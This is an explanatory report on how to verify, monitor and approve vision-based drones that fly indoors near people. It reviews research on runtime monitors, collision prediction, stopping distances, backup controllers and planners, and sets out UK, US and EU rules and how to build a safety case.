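Proofs about vision-based systems usually assume that vision errors in a new place will resemble those in the old one. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to measure whether that assumption still holds.

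The developer first uses recorded runs in one environment to estimate how often the vision system misjudges the robot's position, and by how much. Each estimate is a range, such as "between 2% and 6% of the time", because the data are limited. A program then calculates the highest chance of failure for any combination of values within these ranges.

When the robot moves to a new environment, the developer records some runs there and calculates the probability that its error rates fall within the original ranges. The resulting guarantee has two parts, for example a 90% probability that the new building fits the model and at most a 2% chance of failure if it does. The developer can then count on an overall success rate of only 0.90 × 0.98, or about 88%, because the calculation sets no limit on failures if the building doesn't fit.

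Wider ranges make it more likely that a new building will fall within them, but they also raise the calculated chance of failure. Peper and colleagues tested the method in simulation on two tasks, following waypoints and driving a car up a hill. They report that it reliably distinguished environments like the original from changed ones.

The method suits a drone whose vision software estimates its position and passes the estimate to a separate controller with known behaviour. It doesn't directly fit a policy that turns images straight into commands, because such a policy produces no position estimate to compare with the true position. To get the guarantee for a particular building, a developer also needs to record runs there, with accurate measurements of the robot's true position.

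### What an average means for one building

A proved limit of, say, 15% on a drone's average failure rate doesn't give its failure rate in any one building, even if the assumption about the source of the rooms is true. The same applies to an average from simulation.

The average limits how common bad rooms can be. The drone can fail at least half the time in at most 30% of rooms, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 15%. In general, the share of rooms with a failure rate of at least t cannot exceed the average divided by t, so the drone can fail every time in at most 15% of rooms.

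This rule requires many test flights at the safety levels that matter near people. To prove that no more than one room in 100 has a failure rate of 1% or higher, the developer would need to show that the average failure rate is below 0.01%. By the 3/n rule, that takes about 30,000 flights without a failure, each in a different, randomly chosen room.

A company with drones in thousands of buildings can use a limit on the average crash rate to plan for the total number of crashes, but the limit is much less useful to someone responsible for a single building, particularly one with a known hazard. If that building's lobby has a mirrored wall and few of the sampled rooms had one, the average mostly describes rooms unlike the lobby. Even a few dozen test flights in the lobby would be better evidence.

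Formal verification is closer to what that manager needs because it can examine one particular scene. But a proof based on a digital copy of the lobby goes out of date when the lobby changes. If someone moves a display stand into the flight path, the drone has to detect it during the flight, or something else has to stop the drone.

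## Monitoring the flight and handing over to a backup

Tests and proofs completed before a flight can't cover everything that might be in the room on the day, so a drone flying near people also needs a way to stop when its policy goes wrong. The usual arrangement leaves the visual policy in charge for most of the flight and adds simpler software that can take over:

1. The visual policy turns the latest image into a command.
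2. A runtime monitor, software that checks during flight whether the policy can still be relied on, examines the image, the policy's output or other sensors, and produces a score or an alarm.
3. A switching rule determines who flies. The simplest rule hands over at the first alarm, while others wait for several alarms in a row.
4. Without an alarm, the flight controller carries out the policy's command. After an alarm, a backup controller stops, hovers or lands the drone.

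The handover rule should not return control to the policy as soon as the alarm clears. Otherwise, a drone could stop in front of a window, turn slightly so that the alarm clears, and fly at the window again. A missing result from the monitor should also count as an alarm, because the monitor's program can crash or fall behind.

### What a monitor can check

Some of the clearest recent work on monitors concerns aircraft that use a camera to find the runway. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) defines the first three checks below, and the fourth comes from research on drones.

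- **Operating conditions:** whether the aircraft is within its stated limits, such as light level, speed or permitted area. This check usually applies simple rules to sensors other than the camera.
- **Unusual images:** whether the image differs from the training images. An image that does is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input.
- **Internal features:** whether the numbers inside the network, or its output, resemble those it produces when it is right.
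- **Likely collision:** whether the flight is about to end in a crash.

Dario and colleagues tested their three monitors on a network that draws a box around the runway. They used 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 runways that the network had not trained on, and it was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The first monitor checked the aircraft's position and tilt against the limits of a normal approach. The second measured four properties of each image, including its brightness and the number of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. The third compared the network's internal values with those from correct detections in training.

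| Monitor | Share of the network's errors caught | Share of all images rejected | Share of rejected images that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 21% | 22% |
| Unusual images | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Internal features | 20% | 11% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 41% | 24% |

Together, the monitors caught about half the errors, but they rejected 39% of the images the network had got right. If a monitor rejected images at random, 20% of its rejections would be errors, so the first two monitors did little better than chance. Among the images that passed all three checks, the network was wrong on 17.7%. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

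The team then degraded the images, and the monitors' ranking changed. With heavy random noise, the network failed on 82% of images. The unusual-image monitor rejected every one, while the internal-feature monitor caught about 6% of the errors. With a moderate blur like frosted glass, the network failed on 39% of images, and the unusual-image monitor caught less than a sixth of the errors. A developer therefore can't assume that one kind of monitor will catch the errors that the others miss.

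*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) presents a different internal-feature monitor, built for a network that locates the four corners of a runway. The team broke the network's internal values down into 512 recurring patterns. Some patterns appeared about equally often in images from four different sources, and the examples they inspected showed runway markings, edges and the horizon. Others reflected the look of one source, such as its colours. The monitor checks for 34 of the patterns, most of them of the first kind. It rates an image as untrustworthy by default, and each pattern it finds can only raise that rating. This design is sensible for a drone too, because a lack of evidence leads to a stop.

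The monitor's AUROC was 0.96, meaning it had a 96% chance of scoring a randomly chosen good image higher than a randomly chosen bad one. But the bad images were crops with all four runway corners cut off, which are easy to detect. AUROC also doesn't measure the rates of missed failures and false alarms, which depend on the alarm threshold the developer sets. An assessor needs both rates at the threshold the drone will use.

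Neither team flew an aircraft with its monitor, and runway landing differs from indoor flight. A landing system looks for one object of known shape from a limited range of positions, and it can check its position by satellite. An indoor policy looks for open space, so its command can be right without any particular object present.

### Unusual images and dangerous ones

A monitor for unusual images may raise an alarm at a new poster or a red sofa, even if the policy avoids both. Missing a real obstacle is more dangerous. A clean glass door can look almost the same as an open doorway, with normal brightness, colours and edges. The network's internal features also match those of a real opening, and a collision predictor trained without glass would predict a clear path. When the CAD2RL drone flew into a glass door, a camera-based monitor could easily have missed the door too. To recognise this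 hazard, the drone needs a map that marks the door as off limits or a sensor that detects glass.

A network can also fail on familiar inputs. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use the example of a car that recognizes traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the operating conditions of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is within them, but the network may have had too few examples to learn it. The network may also fail to learn a sign that was in the training data, and a monitor that only compares images with the training set could pass that sign as normal.

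Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, ignore how the images look and measure how well the drone flies. They start with a policy that has a generalization bound on its average cost, then fly it several times in the new place. If the average cost there exceeds the bound by τ over n flights, the probability of a result at least that bad, if the new place were no harder, is at most:

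exp(−2nτ²)

The detector reports a shift when the formula gives 5% or less. Suppose the bound is 0.10 and the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. After five crashes in ten flights, τ is 0.40 and the formula gives 4%, so the detector reports a shift. After four crashes, the formula gives 17%, so it does not report one.

Waiting for five crashes would be unacceptable near people, so the team also counted near misses. In the real flights, the near-miss score rose from 0 at a clearance of 30 centimetres to 1 at contact. With a bound of 0.10 on this score, ten flights that each passed about 15 centimetres from an obstacle would be enough to trigger the detector.

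In simulation, the team changed the number of obstacles without much affecting the policy's performance. Two standard detectors, based on the policy network's scores for its options, flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets as unusual, while the new detector flagged 0.1%. Developers can set limits in advance on the new detector's rates of false alarms and missed shifts, and the team mostly used 5% for each. The detector stayed within those limits, but it often returned "unknown" when the new environments were only slightly harder or easier.

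The team also made ten real flights in each of several settings with a Parrot Swing. The detector correctly raised no alarm in easier rooms, and it raised one when a fan produced wind of about 5 metres per second, which the policy's depth images could not show. In rooms with narrower gaps, its confidence reached only 81%, below the 95% needed for an alarm, so it missed a change that matters indoors. Because the detector needs several completed flights, its alarm can prompt an operator to ground the drone, but it can't prevent a collision during a flight.

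### Predicting a crash during the flight

In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) trained a second network to predict whether the policy would fly the drone into something. The network receives 20 depth images a second and examines the latest four together. If it predicts a collision at any point, the drone stops and lands. The drone, a Parrot Swing, takes about half a second to stop, so the warning has to come about ten images before the impact.

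The team trained the predictor in 10,000 simulated environments and used another 10,000 to refine it and prove a limit on its error rate. They tested it with obstacles in random places, then with extra obstacles hidden behind others. Each time the predictor raised an alarm in a real flight, they repeated the flight without it to see whether the drone would have crashed.

| Result | Random obstacles | Hidden obstacles |
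|---|---|---|
| Policy's failure rate in simulation | 25.3% | 51.4% |
| Proved limit on wrong predictions | 12.8% | 15.4% |
| Wrong predictions in simulation | 10.1% | 12.5% |
| Missed failures in real flights | 0 of 2 | 0 of 9 |
| False alarms in real flights that would have been safe | 1 of 13 | 2 of 6 |

These are the most direct results on whether a monitor can stop a drone in time, but they come from only 30 flights. Even with no misses among 11 failures, the true miss rate could be as high as 24%. The depth images were also synthetic, generated by software from positions measured by motion capture, so the predictor was not tested on glass, glare or missing readings.

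The predictor also had more information than the policy in the test with hidden obstacles. The policy chose a whole manoeuvre from the image at the starting point, while the predictor kept receiving new images as the obstacles came into view. This advantage would be smaller if the policy responded to every new image from the same camera.

Under the guarantee, an alarm counts as correct if it comes at any time before the collision, even too late for the drone to stop. An assessor should therefore ask what share of failures the monitor predicts at least one stopping time ahead.

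Second, the overall error rate can hide missed failures when crashes are rare. In the team's example, 12.5% of cases fail, and the predictor with the fewest errors never raises an alarm. It is right 87.5% of the time but misses every failure. For a policy that crashes once in 1,000 flights, such a predictor would be 99.9% accurate. The team therefore derived separate limits for missed failures and false alarms, and the developer can accept more of one to get fewer of the other.

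Another method, conformal prediction, sets an alarm threshold from past results and needs less data. Its usual guarantee holds on average across possible training sets. In Farid and colleagues' simple example, the average met the 5% target, but many individual predictors did not. A buyer receives only one predictor, so the assessor should ask whether the guarantee applies to it.

Hodge and colleagues reviewed how developers can use OOD detection as evidence throughout a system's life. Peper and colleagues' method, described in the previous section, checks whether vision errors in a new building match those in the old one. The two runway studies examined values inside the network. None of this later work tested a collision predictor on a flying drone.

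### How far the drone travels before it stops

An alarm is useful only if the drone can still stop. By the earlier stopping-distance formula, vt + v²/(2a), a drone with speed v = 2 m/s, delay t = 0.2 s and deceleration a = 4 m/s² needs 0.9 m to stop. It travels 0.4 m before it starts to brake and 0.5 m while braking.

The delay now has to include the monitor, the switching rule and the backup controller, as well as the camera and the motors. Running the monitor on the same small processor as the policy can slow both down, so the developer should measure the delay with everything running.

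The table applies the same delay and braking to other speeds. The third column adds the distance covered by someone walking towards the drone at 1 metre per second. The last column is for a fixed obstacle and an observer who takes 1 second to notice the problem and press a stop switch.

| Drone's speed | Automatic stop, fixed obstacle | Automatic stop, person approaching | Observer with a switch |
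|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.1 m | 0.5 m | 0.6 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.3 m | 0.8 m | 1.3 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.9 m | 1.6 m | 2.9 m |
| 3 m/s | 1.7 m | 2.7 m | 4.7 m |

These distances leave no clearance when the drone stops. If a person can step out of a doorway 1 metre from the drone's path, even a perfect monitor can't make flying at 2 metres per second safe there. A lower speed limit near doorways would help more than a better monitor.

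### What false alarms cost

If frames are independent, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame, running at 10 frames a second, would raise a false alarm about every 100 seconds. A three-minute flight would then have an 83% chance of at least one. To average one false alarm in ten hours, the monitor would need a rate of about 0.0003% per frame.

Each real frame looks much like the one before, so frames are not independent. A patch of sunlight might set off the monitor for 100 frames in a row, and the same 0.1% could then mean one ten-second burst of false alarms about every 2.8 hours. The rate per frame is therefore a poor guide to how often the backup will take over, and an assessor should ask for false alarms per hour of real flight.

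Waiting for three alarms in a row would nearly eliminate independent false alarms, but it would do little to reduce those caused by the sunlight. It would also add 0.2 seconds to the delay, increasing the stopping distance at 2 metres per second from 0.9 to 1.3 metres.

Each false alarm also exposes people to the risks of the backup. Suppose a policy would crash in 1% of flights, the monitor catches 90% of those crashes in time, and the backup causes an accident 5% of the times it takes over. Missed crashes and failed takeovers would cause accidents in about 0.15% of flights. If the monitor also interrupted 8% of the safe flights, close to the 1 in 13 in Farid and colleagues' easier test, the backup would cause accidents in another 0.4%. The monitor would then roughly halve the accident rate, from 1% to about 0.54%, and most of the remaining accidents would begin with a false alarm.

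### Choosing the backup

No backup is safe in every situation, so the choice depends on what has failed and who is nearby.

| Backup | What it needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | A reliable estimate of position or sideways speed | The drone drifts, or someone walks into it |
| Land | A reliable height reading and clear floor below | The rotors come down near feet, a child or furniture |
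| Cut the motors | A switch that works independently of the flight software | The drone falls on whatever is below |

Hovering may rely on the same camera as the policy, because many indoor drones use that camera to estimate their position. If the lights go out, both can fail. The drone can still use its motion sensors to stay level, but it can't measure a slow sideways drift well. A drone drifting at 0.3 metres per second would reach a wall 1 metre away in just over 3 seconds. A separate downward-facing camera would help if the main camera failed, but not in the dark.

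Landing ends the flight without a fall but brings the spinning blades down to the height of ankles and crawling children. It also requires a clear surface, and the drone may be above a table edge or stairs. Farid and colleagues used stop-and-land in a laboratory with nobody underneath.

Cutting the motors relies on the fewest working parts and removes power from the rotors. But the drone then falls, and the higher it was flying, the harder it hits. That may be acceptable for a 56-gram drone but not for a one-kilogram drone. For most drones, cutting the motors should be a last resort, for example when the drone has tipped over or a rotor has caught someone's hair.

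A reasonable sequence is to brake and hover for a few seconds, then land if the area below is clear. If the position estimate has failed, the drone should skip the hover and descend slowly while staying level. The developer should write down which condition triggers each action, because a general instruction to "fail safe" doesn't specify what to do above a person.

The handover is harder if the policy commands the motors directly. In Ou and colleagues' design, a conventional controller keeps the drone level throughout, so the backup only has to replace the policy's speed and turn-rate commands. With direct motor control, the backup may take over a drone that is already tilted or spinning and need time and height to level it.

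An assessor can test the handover in the netted area by covering the camera in flight, switching off the lights, or stopping the monitor's program. Each test should show how far the drone moves before it is under control and whether it touches anything. It is also worth triggering the backup at full speed, because a backup that works from a hover may overshoot at speed.

### Range sensors and command filters

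A few range sensors can check for obstacles without relying on the policy's camera. If a reading falls below the drone's stopping distance plus a margin, a short conventional program makes the drone brake. This program should run on the flight controller or another separate processor, so that a fault in the policy's computer doesn't disable both the policy and the check.

The sensors should also work on a different physical principle, such as ultrasound, because cameras and optical range sensors can both miss clean glass. An angled pane may still reflect the ultrasound away from the drone, so the assessor needs to test the sensors on the room's own panes at several angles. The assessor also needs to check for gaps between the beams and above and below the drone.

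A command filter changes an unsafe command instead of handing over completely. If the nearest obstacle is a distance d beyond the safety margin, the highest speed from which the drone can still stop is:

v = a[√(t² + 2d/a) − t]

With the same delay and braking as before, the filter would let a drone with 0.9 metres of usable distance fly at 2 metres per second. With 0.3 metres left, it would reduce a command of 2 metres per second to about 0.9 metres per second. The policy still steers, so a false reading slows the drone instead of ending the flight.

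A more general method, called a control barrier function, limits how quickly the drone may approach an unsafe state. Farid and colleagues note that methods of this kind typically need explicit limits on errors or on the layout of obstacles, which are often unrealistic for real rooms. These methods also generally give no guarantee for policies that use images. A filter that receives a correct distance can keep the drone from hitting a wall, but its guarantee fails if the sensor does not detect the wall.

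The simple speed formula also assumes a fixed obstacle. If a person may approach, the filter has to subtract the distance they could cover while the drone stops. Even then, someone can walk into a drone that has already stopped. A filter that backs away from people also needs rear-facing sensors, or the drone may reverse into someone else.

### A person with a stop switch

An observer can recognize hazards that no sensor was designed to detect, such as a child getting ready to grab the drone, but may react too slowly to prevent an accident. With the 1-second reaction time assumed above, a drone flying at 2 metres per second would travel 2.9 metres before stopping, which is more than the width of many corridors. A distracted observer would take longer to react.

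The observer may also have no reason to react, because a drone heading for a glass door can look normal until the last metre. A stop switch is therefore more useful against slow problems, such as drift or a person wandering into the area, than against a sudden swerve. At 0.5 metres per second, the drone would stop within about 0.6 metres of the first sign of trouble, so an observer is a more realistic safeguard for slow flights.

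The switch's signal should reach the flight controller without passing through the computer that runs the policy. It helps to have one control to brake and land and a separate, guarded one to cut the motors, so that an anxious observer doesn't drop the drone on someone by mistake. The drone also needs a preset response to losing its radio link. The assessor can measure the observer's delay by triggering unannounced faults in the netted area and recording the time from each fault until the drone starts to brake.

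### Planners with collision guarantees

The alternative to monitoring a visual policy is a conventional planner that checks every path before the drone flies it. *SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026) describes such a planner from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and proves that its paths avoid both fixed and moving obstacles.

SANDO builds a 3D map from a depth camera or lidar and tracks moving obstacles. It divides each planned path into short periods. For each period, it enlarges every moving obstacle by the furthest the obstacle could travel by then, plus allowances for sensor error and the drone's size. It then finds a path that stays in the remaining free space throughout each period, whereas many other planners check only at certain moments.

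In the real flights, the team assumed a top obstacle speed of 0.6 metres per second, allowed 0.3 metres for errors and used a drone radius of 0.45 metres. For a 2-second plan divided into five equal periods, these values would keep the drone's centre about 1 metre from a person's outline in the first period and 1.95 metres in the last. If the assumed speed were 1.5 metres per second, closer to a brisk walk, the distance in the last period would be 3.75 metres, and one person could block most of a room.

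The full guarantee depends on five assumptions:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| No obstacle exceeds the stated speed | A person walks faster than 0.6 m/s, or a child runs |
| The error in each obstacle's estimated position stays within a stated limit | The average error for a walking person was 0.43 m, above the 0.3 m allowance |
| The estimated size of each obstacle is at least its true size | The sensor detects only the near end of a long object |
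| The drone follows its planned path exactly | The typical error in real flights was 0.21 to 0.57 m |
| Any moving obstacle the drone is not yet tracking is in space it has not observed | Someone who was sitting still, and whom the map shows as a fixed object, stands up |

The error allowance covers small violations of the second, third and fourth assumptions, but only if the combined error stays within 0.3 metres. Kondo and colleagues state that the guarantee does not strictly hold on their real drone. The proof also relies on the map of fixed obstacles, so it does not rule out a collision with a glass door that the lidar failed to detect.

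In simulation, SANDO completed all ten runs at each of three levels of crowding when the team supplied the exact positions of the obstacles. With a simulated depth camera, its best results at those levels were eight, six and four completed runs out of ten. The collisions happened mainly because the drone detected moving obstacles too late.

The real drone completed 18 flights without a collision, six among fixed obstacles and 12 with moving ones. Most of the moving obstacles were foam shapes on wheeled platforms. In one flight, a person walked at random, and the drone's centre stayed at least 1.33 metres from the person's centre. Eighteen flights without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 15%, and one flight with one person shows little about how the drone would behave around visitors.

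In one flight that came close to failing, the drone began tracking an obstacle only 1.2 seconds before the two were closest. Over the next 2.5 seconds, 78% of its attempts to find a new path failed. It kept following its previous path, which did not account for that obstacle's movement, but did not hit anything.

An assessor can check more about a planner of this kind than about a visual policy. For example, the 0.43-metre tracking error exceeds the 0.3-metre allowance, so the assessor can tell that the proof does not apply. A visual policy has no such allowance to compare with a measurement. However, SANDO needed a lidar and a small desktop-class computer, which are far too heavy for a 56-gram drone to carry.

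The planner needs its own backup. If SANDO can't find a new path, the drone flies to the end of its last safe one and hovers there. The guarantee covers that spot only until the end of the planned period, after which someone could walk into the drone. Kondo and colleagues considered having the drone fly away from approaching obstacles instead, but that would require open space and a drone faster than everything around it.

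## Deciding whether the drone may fly near people

In the UK, the US and the EU, flying a drone that stays inside a building generally doesn't require an aviation regulator's permission. The operator, the employer and whoever controls the building decide whether it may fly near people, and they have to choose their own standard of evidence.

### Who has authority indoors

The CAA, the UK's aviation regulator, states that aviation legislation does not apply to flights inside buildings, or inside a closed netted structure if the drone cannot escape into the open air. In the US, the FAA states that Part 107, its rules for small drones, does not apply indoors.

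EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, interprets the EU's rules for operating drones as excluding indoor flights. Its guidance defines these as flights in a building or another closed space, such as a silo or a mine, where the drone is very unlikely to escape. The EU's separate product rules for drones, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* (2019), exclude those intended only for indoor use. A model sold for both indoor and outdoor use may still have to meet the product rules, even if the buyer never takes it outside.

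Other laws still apply indoors. Employers generally have to control the risks from equipment used at work, although the details differ by country. In the UK, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 also protects visitors and others the work might harm. If the drone injures someone, a court may have to decide whether the operator, the employer, the building's owner or the drone's maker is liable. A dated record of what each of them knew and decided would be important evidence.

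The CAA requires insurance for all commercial drone flights, and EASA's FAQ, *Drones (UAS)*, notes that most of its member states require it even for drones under 20 kilograms. But these are aviation requirements, so an indoor operator may not be required to have insurance and may not be covered. The insurer should confirm in writing that the policy covers a drone flown indoors by a neural network with people in the room.

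The drone's camera also records people, and the images logged for crash investigations may show staff or visitors. Privacy and data-protection law places duties on drone operators and pilots, according to the European Commission's *Unmanned aircraft* page. The operator should decide before the first flight who can view these images and when to delete them.

The building's owner can set stricter rules than the law does. According to its *University premises* page, Edinburgh Napier University allows only drones under 250 grams indoors, and they must have safety features such as rotor guards. A staff member with a recognised drone-pilot qualification must fly the drone or supervise the flight. The flight's leader must visit the room, complete a risk assessment and restrict access, and the forms are due at least two weeks before the flight. The university's Health and Safety Office makes the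 final decision.

The 56-gram Delft drone would meet the university's weight limit, but the 371-gram REFLEX drone would not. The rule limits how hard a drone can hit someone and how many people are nearby. It sets no maximum collision rate, so the risk assessment has to address how often collisions could happen.

### How EU product law treats the drone

A drone appears to fit the definition of machinery in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which is due to replace the older Machinery Directive in January 2027. Machinery is a set of linked parts, at least one of which moves, joined for a specific application and powered by something other than direct human or animal effort. EASA also lists machinery law among the EU laws that may apply to a drone on sale. Three exclusions make the position less certain:

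- **Air transport.** The regulation excludes means of transport by air. A European Parliament summary explains that the law is about risks from what a machine does, not from transporting goods, people or animals. A drone that only films shelves transports nothing, so this exclusion probably doesn't cover it. A delivery drone is a harder case.
- **Aviation products.** The regulation excludes these only to the extent that EU aviation law covers the same health and safety requirements.
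- **Research machines.** The regulation excludes machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories. This might cover a university prototype, but probably not the same drone in regular use in a hospital corridor.

For outdoor drones, the European Commission's product rules apply machinery requirements only to risks unrelated to flight safety, such as a battery catching fire on the charger. These product rules don't apply to indoor-only drones. According to the Commission's guide to the Machinery Directive, the directive still applies to any of a product's risks that more specific EU law doesn't cover. By that reasoning, machinery law would also cover an indoor-only drone's flight risks. This is an inference from general rules, not an official ruling on drones, so a maker should take legal advice.

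A company that builds a drone for its own use counts as the manufacturer under the machinery regulation, so the regulation applies even if the company doesn't sell the drone.

The EU's AI Act currently adds few requirements for a drone that counts as machinery. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, removed AI in machinery from the direct scope of the Act's high-risk rules, according to law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission will instead add AI requirements to the machinery regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should therefore not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The new requirements should apply by 2 August 2028, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an unofficial guide to the amendment.

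Until then, a buyer should not treat a CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU requirements, as evidence that a visual policy avoids people.

### If the drone can leave the building

The legal position changes if the drone could fly out through a door, window or loading bay, because EASA's indoor exclusion requires escape to be very unlikely. At 2.4 metres per second, a drone 5 metres from an open door could be outside in about two seconds, so the exclusion would be hard to rely on.

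The EU's "open" category covers the lowest-risk outdoor flights, which need no prior authorisation. EASA said in October 2020 that autonomous drones are not allowed in this category because the category's checks of technical requirements are not rigorous enough for them.

EASA describes an autonomous drone as one that uses AI to fly safely and handle unforeseen events without a pilot. An automatic drone follows a route set before the flight, with a pilot ready to intervene. Automatic drones may fly in the open category. A visual policy chooses its own path around obstacles, so it is more like EASA's autonomous drone, even if an observer holds a stop switch. An operator who thinks the drone counts as automatic should ask the national aviation authority before flying.

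Autonomous drones can fly in the "specific" category, which covers riskier operations. Under EASA's *UAS.SPEC.010 General provisions*, the operator normally needs an authorisation before flying, based on a risk assessment and a list of safety measures. The operator must apply for an updated authorisation if a later change affects the assessment's assumptions. The usual assessment method is SORA (specific operations risk assessment), and EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) updated the guidance on it. SORA requires stronger evidence as the risk rises. An indoor operator does not have to use SORA but could sensibly adopt the same principle.

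If the operator wants the drone to stay under the indoor rules, closed doors and nets over openings are more dependable than a software boundary, because the drone's position estimate can drift.

### What aviation guidance on machine learning asks for

Conventional aircraft software follows rules that engineers wrote and can trace back to a requirement. A neural network's behaviour comes from its training data, so checking its code line by line reveals little. Valentin and colleagues describe EASA's proposed guidance for this problem, which calls for "learning assurance", meaning evidence that the developer prepared the data, trained the network and checked the result properly. The guidance also calls for monitoring of the network's input, output and internal representation of the situation.

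Good test results alone are not enough to decide that the drone may fly near people. Valentin and colleagues point out that DO-178C, the main standard for software in commercial aircraft, treats testing as only one part of verification because tests cannot show that no errors remain.

An indoor assessor could borrow much of this by asking the maker for:

- a record of how the developer built the simulator, what it varied and why that range suits the room;
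- results from testers who did not train the policy, using rooms the developers never saw;
- a description of what the drone monitors in flight and what happens after each alarm.

EASA's AI guidance covers Level 1 and 2 applications, in which AI assists a person or works with one, and isn't a ready-made standard for indoor drones. It may not cover a drone that steers itself while a person can only stop it. Monitoring a network's internal representations is also still experimental. Following the guidance voluntarily would improve the safety evidence, but a maker could not call the drone certified on that basis.

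A small drone can't cause an accident on the scale of an airliner crash, so its target failure rate should reflect the injuries it could cause. The target for large passenger aircraft is also impractical to demonstrate through flights alone. It allows no more than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours, which by the 3/n rule would take three billion hours without a failure to show.

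### Building the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Hodge and colleagues explain that someone must approve it before the system is used, and that the operator must keep it up to date while the system is in service. The approver should be a named person who can refuse, ideally someone who doesn't depend on the project's success.

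Suppose a company wants a 200-gram drone with rotor guards to check labels in one storeroom. The values below are illustrative, but a real case needs the same level of detail. The company sets these operating conditions:

- The drone flies only in this storeroom, with the outside door and windows closed.
- The light stays within the range used in the test flights.
- Opaque film covers the glass partition.
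- The flight controller limits speed to 1 metre per second and height to 2 metres.
- At most two trained staff are present, and they stay at least 2 metres from the drone.
- The drone uses the exact software, camera, battery and propellers that the company tested.

The company then turns each safety goal into requirements for particular parts of the system. For example, the drone has to stop before it reaches a person. At 1 metre per second, with someone walking towards it at the same speed, it needs about 0.8 metres to stop under the delay and braking assumed earlier, so a sensor has to detect the person from further away, including from the side. By the 3/n rule, showing that the drone fails to stop for a dummy less than 1% of the time takes about 300 successful trials in a row.

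| Hazard | Main barriers | Evidence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone flies into someone | Speed limit, range sensors, 2-metre distance | Trials with a moving dummy from every direction | A person steps out too close for the drone to stop |
| The drone hits the glass partition | Opaque film | Bench check and flights towards the film | Someone removes the film |
| The drone falls on someone | Low mass, height limit | Weight, fall energy and an impact test | It hits an eye or a small child |
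| A rotor touches skin, hair or an eye | Guards, safety glasses, stop switch | Inspection of every gap and a timed stop | Hair gets in from above or below |
| The drone leaves the building | Closed door and windows | A check before each flight | Someone opens the door during the flight |
| The battery catches fire | Inspection after each crash, supervised charging | Battery test records and inspection log | Hidden damage causes a fire later |

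The drone would gain 3.9 J in a 2-metre fall, about a quarter of the lower US injury threshold. That supports the claim that a fall is unlikely to cause a serious blunt injury to an adult, but the claims about eyes, hair and fire need separate evidence.

Several barriers can fail for the same reason. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of dangerous situations and an observer misses 20%. If the misses are independent, both fail in 2% of situations. But if the observer also misses everything the monitor misses, such as an approach to clean glass, both fail in 10%. The safety case should list anything that could disable two barriers at once, such as darkness, a flat battery or a shared computer.

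### Calculating how often the drone would hit someone

The remaining risk can be estimated with a simple formula:

strikes per hour = collisions per hour × share of collisions that hit a person

Sadeghi and Levine's drone, flying with the full CAD2RL network, had a measured collision rate of about 37 an hour, with a 95% interval of roughly 18 to 68. If we assume that 1% of collisions hit a person, the drone would strike someone about once every 2.7 hours. Across the interval, that ranges from once every 1.5 hours to once every 5.6 hours.

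CAD2RL dates from 2016, so its rate illustrates the calculation but does not predict how a current drone would perform. The table also includes a hypothetical drone that collides once in 100 hours.

| Collision rate | Assumed share that hit a person | Average time between strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 37 an hour (CAD2RL) | 1% | 2.7 hours |
| 1 in 100 hours (hypothetical) | 10% | 1,000 hours |
| 1 in 100 hours (hypothetical) | 1% | 10,000 hours |
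| 1 in 100 hours (hypothetical) | 0.1% | 100,000 hours |

To show with 95% confidence that the drone collides less than once in 100 hours, testers need about 300 hours of flight without a collision, by the 3/n rule. At ten minutes a flight, that is 1,800 flights. If the drone collides once during the test, the total rises to about 474 hours. Both figures assume collisions happen independently at a steady rate and the tests match the planned use. The Delft drone's 17 real flights add up to minutes, not hours.

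The share of collisions that hit a person is harder to establish. It depends on how many people are present, where they stand and whether the policy recognises them. A policy that avoids walls but not people could have a low collision rate, yet a high share of its collisions could hit people. An assessor can't estimate this share from flights in an empty room or flights without collisions. Trials with dummies help, but unlike people, dummies don't reach for the drone or chase it. The assessor should therefore repeat the calculation with several shares and check whether the decision changes. The most cautious choice is 100%, which assumes that every collision hits a person.

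Whether one strike in 10,000 hours is acceptable depends on how much harm it would do and how much the drone flies. One drone flying two hours a day would take nearly 14 years to reach 10,000 hours, but a hundred such drones would take 50 days. If we also assume that one strike in 20 hits an unprotected eye, the fleet would cause an eye strike about every 1,000 days. The company might accept a light bump every 50 days and still require safety glasses.

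Indoor drones have no generally accepted risk limit. Hodge and colleagues note that fields vary widely in how they decide when an autonomous system is safe enough. The approver should compare the drone with other ways of doing the job. A drone that saves someone from climbing a ladder may justify more risk than one that delivers coffee, particularly if the person exposed to the drone is the one who would have climbed.

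### When the approval should end

Like the pass marks for test flights, the conditions for grounding the drone should be in writing before it enters service. Hodge and colleagues recommend logging any violation of the safety requirements that would invalidate the case. For the storeroom drone, the company could use these rules:

- **Stop at once:** the drone touches a person, fails to obey the stop switch, leaves the permitted area or flies with a monitor switched off.
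- **Stop until someone finds the cause:** the drone hits any object, passes closer to a person than its limit, or raises alarms much more often than in testing.
- **Stop until the company repeats the relevant tests:** the maker changes the software or hardware, or someone rearranges the room.

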